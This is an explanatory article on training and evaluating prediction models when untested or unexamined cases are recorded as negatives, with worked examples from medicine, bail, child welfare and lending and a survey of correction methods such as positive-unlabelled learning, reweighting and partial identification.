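# Training and evaluating models when past neglect left labels missing

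## How a case nobody noticed becomes a negative label

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past cases with recorded outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new ones. Hospitals use such models to estimate who has a disease, courts to estimate who will miss a hearing, and tax offices to choose which returns to audit. The recorded outcome of a case is called its label, and it exists because someone took a step that revealed it, such as a doctor ordering a blood test, a judge releasing a defendant before trial, or an inspector auditing a return. If nobody took that step, the outcome is unknown. The people who assemble the data then either leave the case out or, very often, enter it as a negative, so a patient no doctor examined looks the same in the data as one a doctor examined and found healthy.

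UK Biobank, a British research project, tested participants' blood when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) found that 62% of participants whose haemoglobin fell in the range for anaemia had no diagnosis or treatment of anaemia on record. For diabetes the share was 19%. If a model were trained on the anaemia records, most of the anaemic people in its data would be labelled healthy. Labels are also missing more often for some groups than for others, because doctors, police and caseworkers don't look equally hard at every group.

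### Two ways to get a zero

Three symbols keep the bookkeeping straight. Y is the true outcome: 1 if the person is ill (or reoffends, or cheats), 0 if not, whether or not anyone knows. T is the testing decision: 1 if somebody took the step that would reveal Y. S is the recorded label. If the dataset's builders enter untested people as negative, then for each person

S = Y × T.

A person is recorded as 1 only if they were ill and someone tested them, so a recorded 0 can mean either that the person was healthy or that they were ill and nobody tested them.

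Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use this set-up and assume for simplicity that tests are perfectly accurate, so no healthy person ever gets a 1. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many sepsis models take their labels from definitions that require laboratory results, so a patient without the laboratory test is negative by definition. Researchers have a sensible reason to label untested patients this way, since a model trained only on tested patients may apply only to the small fraction whom doctors test.

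The features, X, are the information a model is given about a person, such as age, past visits and blood pressure, and G is the group whose treatment is at issue. The testing probability is the chance that a person with given features and group gets a test. It is easily confused with the detection rate, c, which is the chance that a truly positive person ends up with a positive record. If a ward tests 30 of its 100 patients, and 8 of its 10 ill patients are among those 30 and test positive, the testing probability is 30% and the detection rate is 80%.

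Chang and colleagues also separate two kinds of inequality in testing. Disparate censorship means that testing rates differ between groups. Undertesting means that one group gets fewer tests than another *at the same risk*. A clinic that tests older patients more often because they are sicker shows disparate censorship without necessarily undertesting anyone. A clinic that tests 20% of each group, when one group has twice the risk, has no disparate censorship but undertests the riskier group. Undertesting harms the labels only if some of the people who went untested were sick.

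Y may be unreliable too. Jeong and colleagues distinguish between a blood value in the disease range, a clinician's awareness of the condition, and a diagnosis code on file. A single low reading may be temporary, and a clinician may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. A missing diagnosis record is therefore weaker evidence of a missed case than it first appears.

### Four routes to a missing label

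Most simply, a missed case becomes a negative label when an untested person is coded as negative. If a man with mild anaemia never goes to the doctor, he has no diagnosis code for it, so a model trained on diagnosis codes has him labelled as not having anaemia.

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail makes it impossible for him to miss his court date, so nobody learns whether he would have come back. No later check can recover that outcome. The untested man's haemoglobin, by contrast, is low whether or not anyone measures it, and a blood test next month could still show it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes that people observe only for the cases an earlier decision selected, and writers now apply it to untested patients as well. Loans have the same structure as bail, since a lender never sees whether a rejected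 applicant would have repaid. Over 60% of Americans live in jurisdictions where judges consult risk-assessment tools before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

Sometimes everyone has a label, but it measures the wrong thing. Courts cannot observe reoffending, so risk tools predict re-arrest, and a burglar who reoffends but is never caught is labelled as not having reoffended. Re-arrest is a proxy label. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, gives another example, the cost of care used as a proxy for the need for care. Proxies can err in both directions. When police arrest an innocent person, the label is 1 although Y is 0, and S = Y × T no longer describes the data.

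In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat this error in the proxy as a separate problem from selective labels. The distinction is useful because the two often occur together. For example, re-arrest is both a poor measure of reoffending and available only for people a judge released. They also warn about decisions that change the outcome itself. A blood test doesn't change a patient's haemoglobin, but a child-welfare agency that steps in after a report may prevent the harm a model is meant to predict. A model trained on the later outcomes will then underestimate the risk to the children the agency helped most.

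The remaining route is through annotators, who leave out whatever seems unimportant or obvious when they describe a picture. In one example from *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015), a caption omits a bicycle that is plainly in the photograph. In another, nobody calls the bananas yellow because bananas usually are. A classifier trained on such captions learns what people mention. Misra and colleagues compared captions with a full inventory of the objects in the same images and found that the most neglected object appeared in captions about half as often as in the pictures.

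Radiologists also leave findings out of their reports, for good professional reasons. An intensive care doctor who orders a chest X-ray to check the position of a tube wants to hear about the tube, and the report may omit a mildly enlarged heart. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-read images from a public dataset. The radiologists found an enlarged heart on 32 images, but the original reports for 14 of these did not mention it. Those 14 made up only 7% of the 195 reports without a mention. A small error rate among the negative labels can therefore mean that nearly half of the positives are mislabelled. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore treat an unmentioned finding as unlabelled, which is a form of positive-unlabelled learning.

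### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. Doctors detect 80% of the ill people in A and 40% of those in B, and everyone else goes into the data as negative. A model trained on these records, whose only input is a person's group, predicts a risk of 8% for everyone in A and 4% for everyone in B.

A model is calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. For example, of the people to whom it assigns an 8% risk, about 8 in 100 turn out positive. A common check divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. If this observed-to-expected ratio is above 1, the model underestimated the risk.

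| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 100 | 100 |
| Ill and on record | 80 | 40 |
| Predicted risk | 8% | 4% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, using the records | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, using the truth | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Apparent precision of a perfect classifier | 80% | 40% |

The model understates everyone's risk, and B's much more than A's, but checking it against the records shows no error. A clinic that invites everyone with a predicted risk above 5% would invite all of A and none of B, although the two groups are equally ill.

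The last row of the table is more troubling. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 100 ill people in each group. Only 80 of them in A and 40 in B carry a positive label, so its measured precision, the share of flagged people with a positive label, would be 80% in A and 40% in B. An auditor would report 60 false alarms in B, although all 60 people are ill. A second classifier that flagged only the people with positive labels would get a perfect score on every measure while missing 80 ill people, 60 of them in B. Anyone who used these records to choose between the two would pick the worse one. Training and evaluation fail in the same direction because both rely on S.

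The problem is harder to see in some measures than in others. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, so pure chance gives 0.5. Scored against the records, the perfect classifier has an AUROC of about 0.99 in A and 0.97 in B, because few of the recorded negatives are ill (20 of 920 and 60 of 960). This result relies on the example's simplifying assumption that detection depends only on the group. If detection also depends on something the model can see, such as how often a person visits a doctor, a model can raise its AUROC by learning who gets tested.

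Hiding the group from the model would make its errors equal across the groups but would not remove them. The model would predict 6% for everybody, and the true observed-to-expected ratio would be 1.67 in both groups. Measured against the records, though, the ratios would be 1.33 in A and 0.67 in B, and an auditor would conclude that the model exaggerates the risk in B. The recorded counts of 80 and 40 are consistent with equal illness and unequal detection, but they are just as consistent with illness really being half as common in B. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* states more generally that observational data alone cannot separate biased labels from real differences.

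### Leaving out the untested

Dropping the untested people and learning from the rest doesn't solve the problem, because the people with a definitive answer are a skewed sample. Doctors tend to send people for the definitive test when an earlier, cheaper test suggests disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this as "work-up bias" in 1978, and Begg and Greenes analysed it as "verification bias" in 1983. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also lists the names referral bias and ascertainment bias.

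*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* (2008) contains a hypothetical cancer-screening programme that shows the size of the effect. Of 500 people who have a scan, 100 have an abnormal result; 75 of them agree to a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Estimates of the scan's sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) depend on what the analyst does with the 385 people who had no biopsy.

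| Treatment of the people without a biopsy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 91% | 58% |
| Enter them as negative | 91% | 89% |
| Assume they resemble biopsied people with the same scan result | 57% | 91% |

The bottom row follows the logic of Begg and Greenes. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so the 360 people with a normal scan and no biopsy should include about 45 more cases, all of which the scan missed. Neither simpler treatment counts those 45 people as cases, so both make the scan look far better at catching cancer than it probably is. The correction is fragile because it rests on only five patients whose biopsies found cancer after a normal scan. With four such patients the estimated sensitivity would be about 63%, and with six about 53%.

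Economists met the same difficulty with wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. James Heckman showed in the 1970s that a regression on workers alone can show a link between a woman's wage and her having children even if children affect only whether she works. The Nobel Prize's biography *James J. Heckman* mentions his method for removing this sample-selection bias, the Heckman correction, in its account of his economics prize. Machine learning researchers took up the subject late. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trace its history from the diagnostic studies of 1978 and 1983 to the 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The problem became more urgent because people wanted to compare algorithms with the judges and doctors they might replace. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans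 make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

### When tested people can stand in for untested ones

The bottom row of the screening table needs an assumption, and statisticians call it missing at random. The name misleads, since it does not mean that testing is haphazard. It means that among people with the same recorded features, whether someone got a test carries no further information about whether they are ill. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use the assumption to recover how accurate and how fair an algorithm could be when outcomes exist only for selected people. For an untested-means-negative dataset it implies

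P(S = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | X).

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the probability of being tested. An analyst who knows who was tested can estimate that probability and divide by it. If doctors in the two-group example had tested a random 80% of group A and a random 40% of group B, dividing the recorded rates of 8% and 4% by 0.8 and 0.4 would give the true rate of 10% in both groups.

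The division is undefined when the testing probability is zero and very unstable when it is close to zero. Weighting therefore also requires overlap, which means that every kind of case must have some real chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, doubt that this holds where experts make the selection. If every judge detains defendants with a certain kind of record, the data contain no released defendants of that kind, and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

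Unobserved confounding is harder to spot. It occurs when information missing from the data influenced both the testing decision and the outcome. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) models it in bail cases as a hidden factor that affects both the judge's decision and whether the defendant appears in court. For example, a judge might see a defendant's family in the courtroom, or a doctor might notice that a patient is grey and sweating. If that information isn't recorded, the missing-at-random assumption fails, because people with identical records may have looked different to the person deciding.

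Selective testing can reverse a model's ranking of patients by risk, as well as produce a wrong average. Schubert and colleagues study heart disease that does not show on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Invented numbers illustrate the mechanism they describe. Of 1,000 people with a normal ECG, 50 have blocked arteries. Doctors send 100 of the 1,000 for definitive testing, mostly because of worrying chest pain, and 40 of those 100 prove to be ill. Doctors also test people with an abnormal ECG more or less routinely, and 20% of them prove to be ill. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore goes with twice the risk of an abnormal one, while only 10 of the 900 untested people with a normal ECG are ill. A model trained on the tested patients with only the ECG as input would learn the reversed ranking. More data on tested patients would not correct it,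 because the ranking is right for those patients.

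## What the records alone can and cannot reveal

Dividing a recorded rate by the testing probability works only for an analyst who knows which people had the test. Many datasets don't contain that. A file of diagnosis codes shows who has a diagnosis of anaemia, but not which of the other people ever had a blood test. The analyst then has one number for each kind of person, the share with a positive record. As long as no healthy person gets a positive record,

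recorded rate = true risk × detection rate.

A recorded rate of 4% is equally consistent with a true risk of 5% if 80% of cases are detected, 10% if 40% are detected, or 20% if 20% are detected. A larger dataset of the same kind would measure the 4% more precisely, but it would not help distinguish between these possibilities. The records show that the true risk is at least 4% and could be any higher value.

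Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, show the same thing in the formula that a fitting procedure maximises. For each person, the predicted risk and the predicted detection rate appear in it only multiplied together. Doubling every risk and halving every detection rate therefore doesn't change the fit, and neither does swapping the two models. As a result, the fitted "risk" model can end up predicting who gets diagnosed, while the "detection" model predicts who is ill.

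Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 people with four features. Two features governed the outcome, and the other two governed how soon a diagnosis came. Half the people were positive, and half of those had no diagnosis when follow-up ended. Ordinary logistic regression, which counted the undiagnosed as negative, reached an AUROC of 0.81 against the true outcome. A model that let both risk and detection depend on all four features scored 0.57. When Weng and Engelhard specified which two features governed detection, that model reached 0.90, as good as a model trained on the true labels. The records were identical, so the improvement came entirely from this outside knowledge.

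### If detection were the same for everyone

The oldest such piece of knowledge is an assumption that every positive has the same chance of a positive record. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, called it "selected completely at random" and derived the formula that most later work builds on:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(S = 1 | X) / c.

The recorded rate is the true risk times c, and c is the same for everyone, so dividing the recorded rate by c gives the true risk. A model trained with every unrecorded person as a negative is therefore wrong only by a constant factor, so it already ranks people in the right order.

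If an analyst knows c, the formula also gives the chance that someone without a positive record is ill. Writing g for the recorded rate among people with the same features, that chance is

((1 − c) / c) × (g / (1 − g)).

Suppose 200 of 2,000 people are ill and doctors detect 60% of them, regardless of their features. The recorded rate is 6%. The formula gives each person without a record a 4.3% chance of being ill, which matches the 80 missed cases among those 1,880 people. Elkan and Noto enter each of the 1,880 in the training data twice, once as a positive with a weight of 4.3% and once as a negative with a weight of 95.7%.

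The difficulty is finding c, the share of positives that were recorded. Elkan and Noto reason that among people who are certain to be positive given their features, the recorded rate is c, so they average the model's predictions over the recorded positives. They tested this on an artificial example with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, in which they labelled 20% of the positives. The method estimated c at 0.1928 from only 20 labelled points.

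The method assumes that the features of every recorded positive identify the disease with certainty, which medical features rarely do. If the features for the same 2,000 people carried no information about the disease, the model would predict 6% for everybody. The average over the recorded positives would then also be 6%, so the estimate of c would be 6% instead of 60%, and dividing 6% by 6% would lead to the conclusion that everyone is ill. Real features carry some information, but they still make the estimate of c too low and the estimate of prevalence too high.

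A constant detection rate is not enough to recover prevalence. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), lists further assumptions that would make this possible. The strongest is that positives and negatives never share the same features. A weaker one requires only a recognisable subgroup in which everyone is positive. If 60% of the patients in that subgroup have a diagnosis, the detection rate c is 60%. The weakest requires that the negatives contain no subset whose features are distributed just like those of the positives. All of these assumptions are claims about the disease and must come from outside the records.

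If the rate c is constant, recorded positives are a random sample of all positives, and the share of them that a classifier flags is a fair estimate of its sensitivity, even when c is unknown. Estimating precision requires the value of c because some apparent false alarms are real cases.

A constant detection rate, c, is a doubtful assumption, because severe cases reach a doctor sooner than mild ones and people who make more visits get more tests. When Jeong and colleagues checked this in UK Biobank, the share of people with diabetes-range blood values who had a diabetes record ranged from 20% to 98%, depending on their other features. A single c also doesn't correct for unequal detection between groups. In the example with groups A and B, doctors detected 60% of ill people overall, and dividing both recorded rates by 0.6 gives 13.3% for A and 6.7% for B. B's estimated rate is still half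 of A's, although the true rate is 10% in both.

### If detection depends on features

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) proposes letting the detection rate vary with some of a person's features. Among positives who share those features, chance must still determine who gets a label. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) then shows how to train a model if the rates are known.

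Ordinary inverse weighting doesn't work here because it needs labelled examples of both kinds, and nobody labels negatives. A different method uses the detection rate to adjust both counts. If the rate is 40%, each recorded positive stands for 2.5 positives, 1.5 of whom are among the apparent negatives, so the method counts that person as 2.5 positives and subtracts 1.5 negatives. In group B, the 40 recorded cases become 100 positives and the 960 apparent negatives become 900, and both figures are correct. If the analyst guessed a detection rate of 20%, the method would count 200 ill people, and if the guess were 60%, it would count 67.

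Usually nobody knows the detection rates, and they are hard to estimate from the same records because those records can be used to estimate only the product of the detection rate and the probability of disease. Bekker and colleagues address this by requiring detection to depend on fewer features than the disease does. If detection depends only on, say, the clinic a patient attends, the rate is constant within each clinic, so methods for a constant rate can be applied to each clinic separately, given the extra assumption each method needs. For larger problems, they estimate how likely each person without a recorded diagnosis is to be ill, refit a risk model and a detection model to those estimates, and repeat.

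The restriction is easy to defend if researchers collected a feature after the labelling, or if the feature is a raw sensor reading that no clinician could interpret, because it cannot then have directly influenced who got a label. It is harder to defend in ordinary medical records, because doctors order tests based on symptoms and risk factors that also predict the disease. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes what it presents as a more general assumption, but this is still an assumption about labelling.

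Diagnosis dates can also help identify true negatives. A mixture cure model predicts both whether a person will ever have the outcome and when a diagnosis would come. If new diagnoses stop while follow-up continues, the model treats the people still undiagnosed as true negatives. In the simulation with four features, a model of this type reached 0.89 without information about which features governed detection. Weng and Engelhard recommend it when detection is selective and the features responsible are unknown, as in their study of autism among 33,137 children, 1.28% of whom had a diagnosis. But the method assumes that everyone with the outcome is eventually diagnosed. A child whom no specialist ever assesses looks like a negative however long follow-up lasts. The autism study could not have detected this problem because it counted children still undiagnosed after age nine as true negatives.

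### If the records show who was tested

Hospital databases often list laboratory orders, and courts know whom they released. When the data include T, which records who was tested, the analyst can tell negative results from missing tests. Under the missing-at-random assumption, tested and untested people with the same features are equally likely to be ill. A model trained only on tested people can then estimate the probability of illness for every kind of person that doctors sometimes test.

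Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) apply this to calls to a child-welfare hotline in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*. They want to predict the risk that someone reports a child again within six months if the agency does not investigate, so they train on the calls it did not investigate. Besides missing at random and overlap, they assume that investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome. They say the missing-at-random assumption cannot be tested but may be reasonable here, because the data include most of what the call workers see.

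A model can estimate risk correctly for each kind of person and still get a misleading score when it is tested only on people whose outcomes are known. Coston and colleagues point out that calls about adults with a history of abuse are more likely to be investigated, and that the agency has more information about those families. A model may therefore separate high from low risk better among them than among the uninvestigated families whose outcomes an analyst would use to test it.

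An invented clinic has 100 older and 100 younger patients. A model is correct for 90% of the older patients and 70% of the younger ones, or 80% overall. Doctors test 80 of the older patients but only 20 of the younger. Among tested patients, the model is correct 86% of the time, six percentage points above its accuracy for all patients.

Inverse-probability weighting weights each tested patient by one divided by their probability of being tested. Each tested older patient counts as 1.25 people and each tested younger patient as 5, which restores the 100 patients in each group and gives an estimate of 80%. Outcome regression predicts the result for everyone, tested or not, and averages the predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) applies outcome regression to lending, after noting that selectively labelled data cannot identify a model's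 average error, or disparities that depend on the true outcome, without further assumptions.

A doubly robust estimate combines the two. For each patient, let L be 1 if the model was right and 0 if not, m(X) the analyst's prediction of L, and π(X) the testing probability. The estimate is the average over all patients of

m(X) + (T / π(X)) × (L − m(X)).

Untested patients contribute only a prediction, while tested patients' results are also used to correct the predictions. Suppose the analyst ignores age and predicts 86% for everybody. The actual rate is 4 points higher for older patients and 16 points lower for younger ones. With correct weights the two groups count equally, so the correction averages minus 6 points and the estimate is 80%. If the predictions of 90% and 70% are right but the weights are wrong, the corrections average zero and the estimate is again 80%. Coston and colleagues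 favour the method because only one of the two models, the one for predictions or the one for weights, needs to be right.

The doubly robust approach offers no protection if the missing-at-random assumption is false. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the approach to models that move to a new hospital with different patients. In experiments with real intensive-care patients and simulated outcomes, its estimator had less bias in the new hospitals than methods that corrected only for the missing labels or only for the change of patients. In further simulations, an unrecorded variable influenced both who got a label and the outcome. As that influence grew, every estimator compared became more biased, including the paper's own. Researchers can partly check from the data whether overlap holds, but they cannot directly check whether the labels are missing at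 random.

### Cases that experts never test

All of these repairs also need overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that they can therefore fail even if the data contain everything the expert knew, because judges and doctors decide whom to release or test by predicting the same outcome the model is supposed to learn. The easier a case is to predict, the more consistently they treat it, and the cases they all decline to release or test never receive a label. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants will still produce a score for him by extrapolating from people facing other charges.

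De-Arteaga and colleagues examined this with 83,311 referrals to the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. It was known only for calls that workers had sent for investigation. In the real data, the missing outcomes seemed to do little damage. Workers confidently screened out few calls, and the model gave those calls fairly low scores. The researchers then simulated decisions and outcomes so that confident screening-out was common and always correct. In this simulation, a model trained on the investigated calls did badly on the screened-out ones, and testing it on the investigated calls did not reveal the failure.

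De-Arteaga and colleagues' remedy is to trust the experts where they agree. If the estimated chance of an investigation is below 5%, they add the call to the training data with the worker's implied verdict as its label, and they use weighting for the rest. That makes sense if the experts agree because of what they know, but if doctors consistently overlook a disease in some group, the added labels will repeat their neglect. The researchers leave the case of shared misconceptions to future work.

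Coston and colleagues would drop the cases without overlap because the decision about them is nearly certain. That is reasonable for a tool that helps call workers with doubtful calls, but a tool meant to find people whom nobody thinks to test cannot leave those people out.

### When unequal testing leaves the ranking intact

A clinic with 100 open appointments may only need to know which patients are at highest risk, and missing labels distort that ranking less easily than they distort the risk estimates themselves. A patient's recorded rate is their true risk multiplied by their detection rate. If one patient has a higher true risk than another and at least as high a detection rate, the recorded rates therefore rank the two correctly. Unequal testing harms a model's ranking only when detection falls steeply enough as risk rises to reverse the order of the recorded rates.

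Chang and colleagues worked out what this implies for differences between groups. Their definition of undertesting compares testing rates at each level of risk and sums over the levels where one group's rate is lower. Two groups can therefore each be undertested relative to the other, at different levels of risk. They measure ranking by the AUROC within each group and by a cross-group version, the chance that a random ill person in one group ranks above a random healthy person in the other. They define a gap as a difference between the groups on either measure. They consider three settings.

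When two groups have the same mix of features and the same risk given those features, doctors can test one group far less without creating a gap between them in the model's predictions. The features the model uses don't distinguish the groups, so the missing labels affect both equally. The predicted risks are still too low for everyone, and a clinic that uses a fixed cut-off will overlook ill people in both groups.

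**The features differ.** People with the same features have the same risk, but one group more often has the dangerous ones. The result now depends on which group doctors neglect. Invented numbers show why, for a model that sees only a patient's risk band:

| | Medium band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 30% |
| Share of patients from the riskier group | 30% | 70% |
| Recorded rate if doctors test only the safer group | 14% | 9% |
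| Recorded rate if doctors test only the riskier group | 6% | 21% |

Neglecting the riskier group removes most of the labels from the high band and reverses the order, whereas neglecting the safer group removes most of them from the medium band, where their loss damages the ranking less. Chang and colleagues prove a version of this for doctors who test everyone above a risk threshold that differs by group. In their simulations, the gap in AUROC grew as doctors tested the high-risk group less. When doctors neglected the low-risk group instead, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of that group's cases.

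**The same features can mean different risks in different groups.** Heart attacks can present differently in women and men. There may still be no gap if, within each group, doctors weigh symptoms in proportion to how strongly each predicts the disease, even if they set the threshold for testing too high. Chang and colleagues call this "parallel boundaries". This condition fails if doctors look for typically male symptoms in everybody, because they then test women with those symptoms but not women at higher risk who have other symptoms. In the simulations, the gaps widened as the true pattern of disease diverged from the pattern that doctors tested for.

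The proofs assume that the features determine illness perfectly and that doctors apply sharp thresholds, and Chang and colleagues say it is unclear how far these assumptions hold in practice. The simulations also gave every patient below the threshold a 5% chance of a test. Without those tests there might have been nothing to learn from, so the reassuring results come from simulations in which overlap holds.

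They then looked for unequal testing in MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital records, comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients. Of nine common tests, doctors ordered seven significantly less often for Black patients. Doctors ordered a basic metabolic panel, which can show kidney injury, in 71.3% of White patients' admissions and 63.7% of Black patients'. For blood cultures, which are used in definitions of sepsis, the figures were 15.2% and 13.0%. These differences are disparate censorship by definition. Whether they are also undertesting depends on how ill the untested patients were, which the hospital did not measure.

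## How far the truth can be bounded when reasons for testing went unrecorded

When the missing-at-random assumption fails, reweighting the tested patients can give the wrong answer, but the data still rule out some answers. Partial identification means reporting the full range of values that fit the data and the assumptions an analyst is willing to defend, instead of a single number.

Suppose a hospital tested 30% of its patients and 10% of those tests were positive. If the tests are accurate, tested patients who are ill make up 3% of all patients, and prevalence is

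3% + 70% × (risk among the untested).

Only the risk among the untested is unknown, so each assumption about it gives a range for prevalence.

| Assumption about untested patients | Their risk | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 3% to 73% |
| No riskier than tested patients | 0% to 10% | 3% to 10% |
| Within five percentage points of tested patients | 5% to 15% | 6.5% to 13.5% |
| Same risk as tested patients | 10% | 10% |

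The top row gives the worst-case bounds. They are 70 points apart because 70% of patients went untested.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests were so scarce that worst-case bounds on the share of people infected were almost uninformative. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) found that these bounds were more than 98 percentage points apart in each of the three places it examined. The paper narrows them by assuming testing monotonicity (the table's second row), which was credible because people generally needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) starts from the same worst-case bounds, which it traces to the economist Charles Manski's work in 1989, and tightens them by assuming a limit on how selective testing can be.

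Testing monotonicity, the assumption that tested people are at least as likely to be ill as untested people, is much less safe when past neglect may have affected who was tested. If tests go mainly to people who visit often or press their doctor for one, the untested may well be sicker. Unequal testing also leaves analysts knowing least about the neglected group. Suppose doctors tested 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and 10% of the tests in each group were positive. With no assumption about the untested, the share who are ill could be anywhere from 6% to 46% in A and from 3% to 73% in B. Because these ranges overlap, they can't show which group is more often ill.

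### The confounding function

A single limit for a whole hospital is crude, because a model predicts risk from each patient's features. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, therefore set limits separately for each kind of person. They define the confounding function as the risk among untested people minus the risk among tested people with the same features:

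δ(X) = P(Y = 1 | T = 0, X) − P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X).

With π(X) as the testing probability, the true risk is

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X) + (1 − π(X)) × δ(X).

The data supply every term on the right-hand side except δ(X). If δ(X) is zero for everyone, the labels are missing at random. Letting it take any value that keeps the untested people's risk between 0% and 100% gives the worst-case bounds. An analyst can set limits on δ(X) anywhere between these two extremes, and the limits may differ from one kind of person to another. The method still needs overlap.

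Limits on δ(X) also put limits on a model's calibration. For example, a model might assign a risk of 10% to each of 1,000 patients. Doctors test 300 of them and find 30 ill, a rate of 10%. If the analyst assumes that the risk among the other 700 is within five percentage points of that rate, between 35 and 105 of them are ill. The total is then 65 to 135, against 100 predicted, so the observed-to-expected ratio lies between 0.65 and 1.35.

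Sensitivity is harder to bound because hidden cases change both the number of ill people the model flags and the total number of ill people. In the next example, a model flags 400 of 2,000 patients. The analyst assumes that untested patients are between half and twice as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same flag status.

| | Tested | Ill among tested | Untested | Ill among untested |
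|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 200 | 25 to 100 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 10 | 1,200 | 15 to 60 |

Sensitivity is lowest if the hidden cases are as few as possible among flagged patients and as many as possible among the rest. The model then flags 75 of 145 ill people, or 52%. In the opposite case it flags 150 of 175, or 86%. Using only tested patients would give 83%, close to the top of the range, and the missing-at-random assumption would give 71%. With many features, finding these bounds becomes an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. In simulations by Rambachan and colleagues, the estimated bounds on sensitivity were off by at most 0.004 on average, even with only 500 cases.

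To bound the value of a decision rule, an analyst first assigns a gain or loss to each combination of decision and outcome. For a lender, the worst case is that the applicants it funds default at the highest rate the limits allow, while those it refuses would have defaulted at the lowest. A cautious lender can choose the rule with the best worst case. Rambachan and colleagues show that, under this rule, the lender takes a weighted average of each applicant's lowest and highest possible risk, with weights that depend on the gains and losses, and funds everyone whose average is below a cut-off.

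### What the limits changed for a bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. The bank funded about a third. Of the funded loans, 2.0% defaulted within five months, but nobody knows how many of the others would have defaulted if funded. The bank's records are unlikely to contain everything that affected whether a loan was funded, because an applicant may turn down a loan after getting a better offer elsewhere.

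The researchers assumed that unfunded applications were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same features, but no more than a set number of times as likely. They then repeated the calculation with higher limits. This is sensitivity analysis, which tests how strong a hidden influence must be to change the conclusion. The practice goes back at least to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer.

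An ordinary credit score, trained only on funded loans, had a mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome) of 0.143 with the multiple at 1. With a multiple of 2, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. It could fall because extra defaults improve predictions that put the risk above 50%. An error of 0.143 is oddly high for such a rare outcome, since predicting 2% for every funded loan would give about 0.02. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how the bounds behave than for describing a usable credit score. The score's AUROC was 0.637 with a multiple of 1, and between 0.575 and 0.705 with a multiple of 1.5.

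The researchers also built a cautious score, which predicts each applicant's highest possible risk. It can rank people differently from the ordinary score. Suppose the multiple is 2. Applicants who default 2.5% of the time when funded, and are funded 80% of the time, have a highest possible risk of 3.0%. Applicants who default 2% of the time when funded, but are funded only 10% of the time, have a highest possible risk of 3.8%. If the bank funded only the third of applications with the lowest predicted risk, switching from the ordinary to the cautious score would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications in its data.

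A comparison of mean squared error between income groups held up better. With a multiple of 1, the ordinary score's error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The two ranges didn't overlap until the multiple reached 1.69, which Rambachan and colleagues call the breakdown level. Even then, the gap would vanish only in the worst case, roughly where unfunded higher-income applicants were 1.69 times as risky as funded ones and there was no such difference among lower-income applicants. The gap in AUROC was small to begin with, at 0.616 below the median and 0.603 above, and the ranges overlapped almost completely with a multiple of 1.25.

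### Where the limits come from

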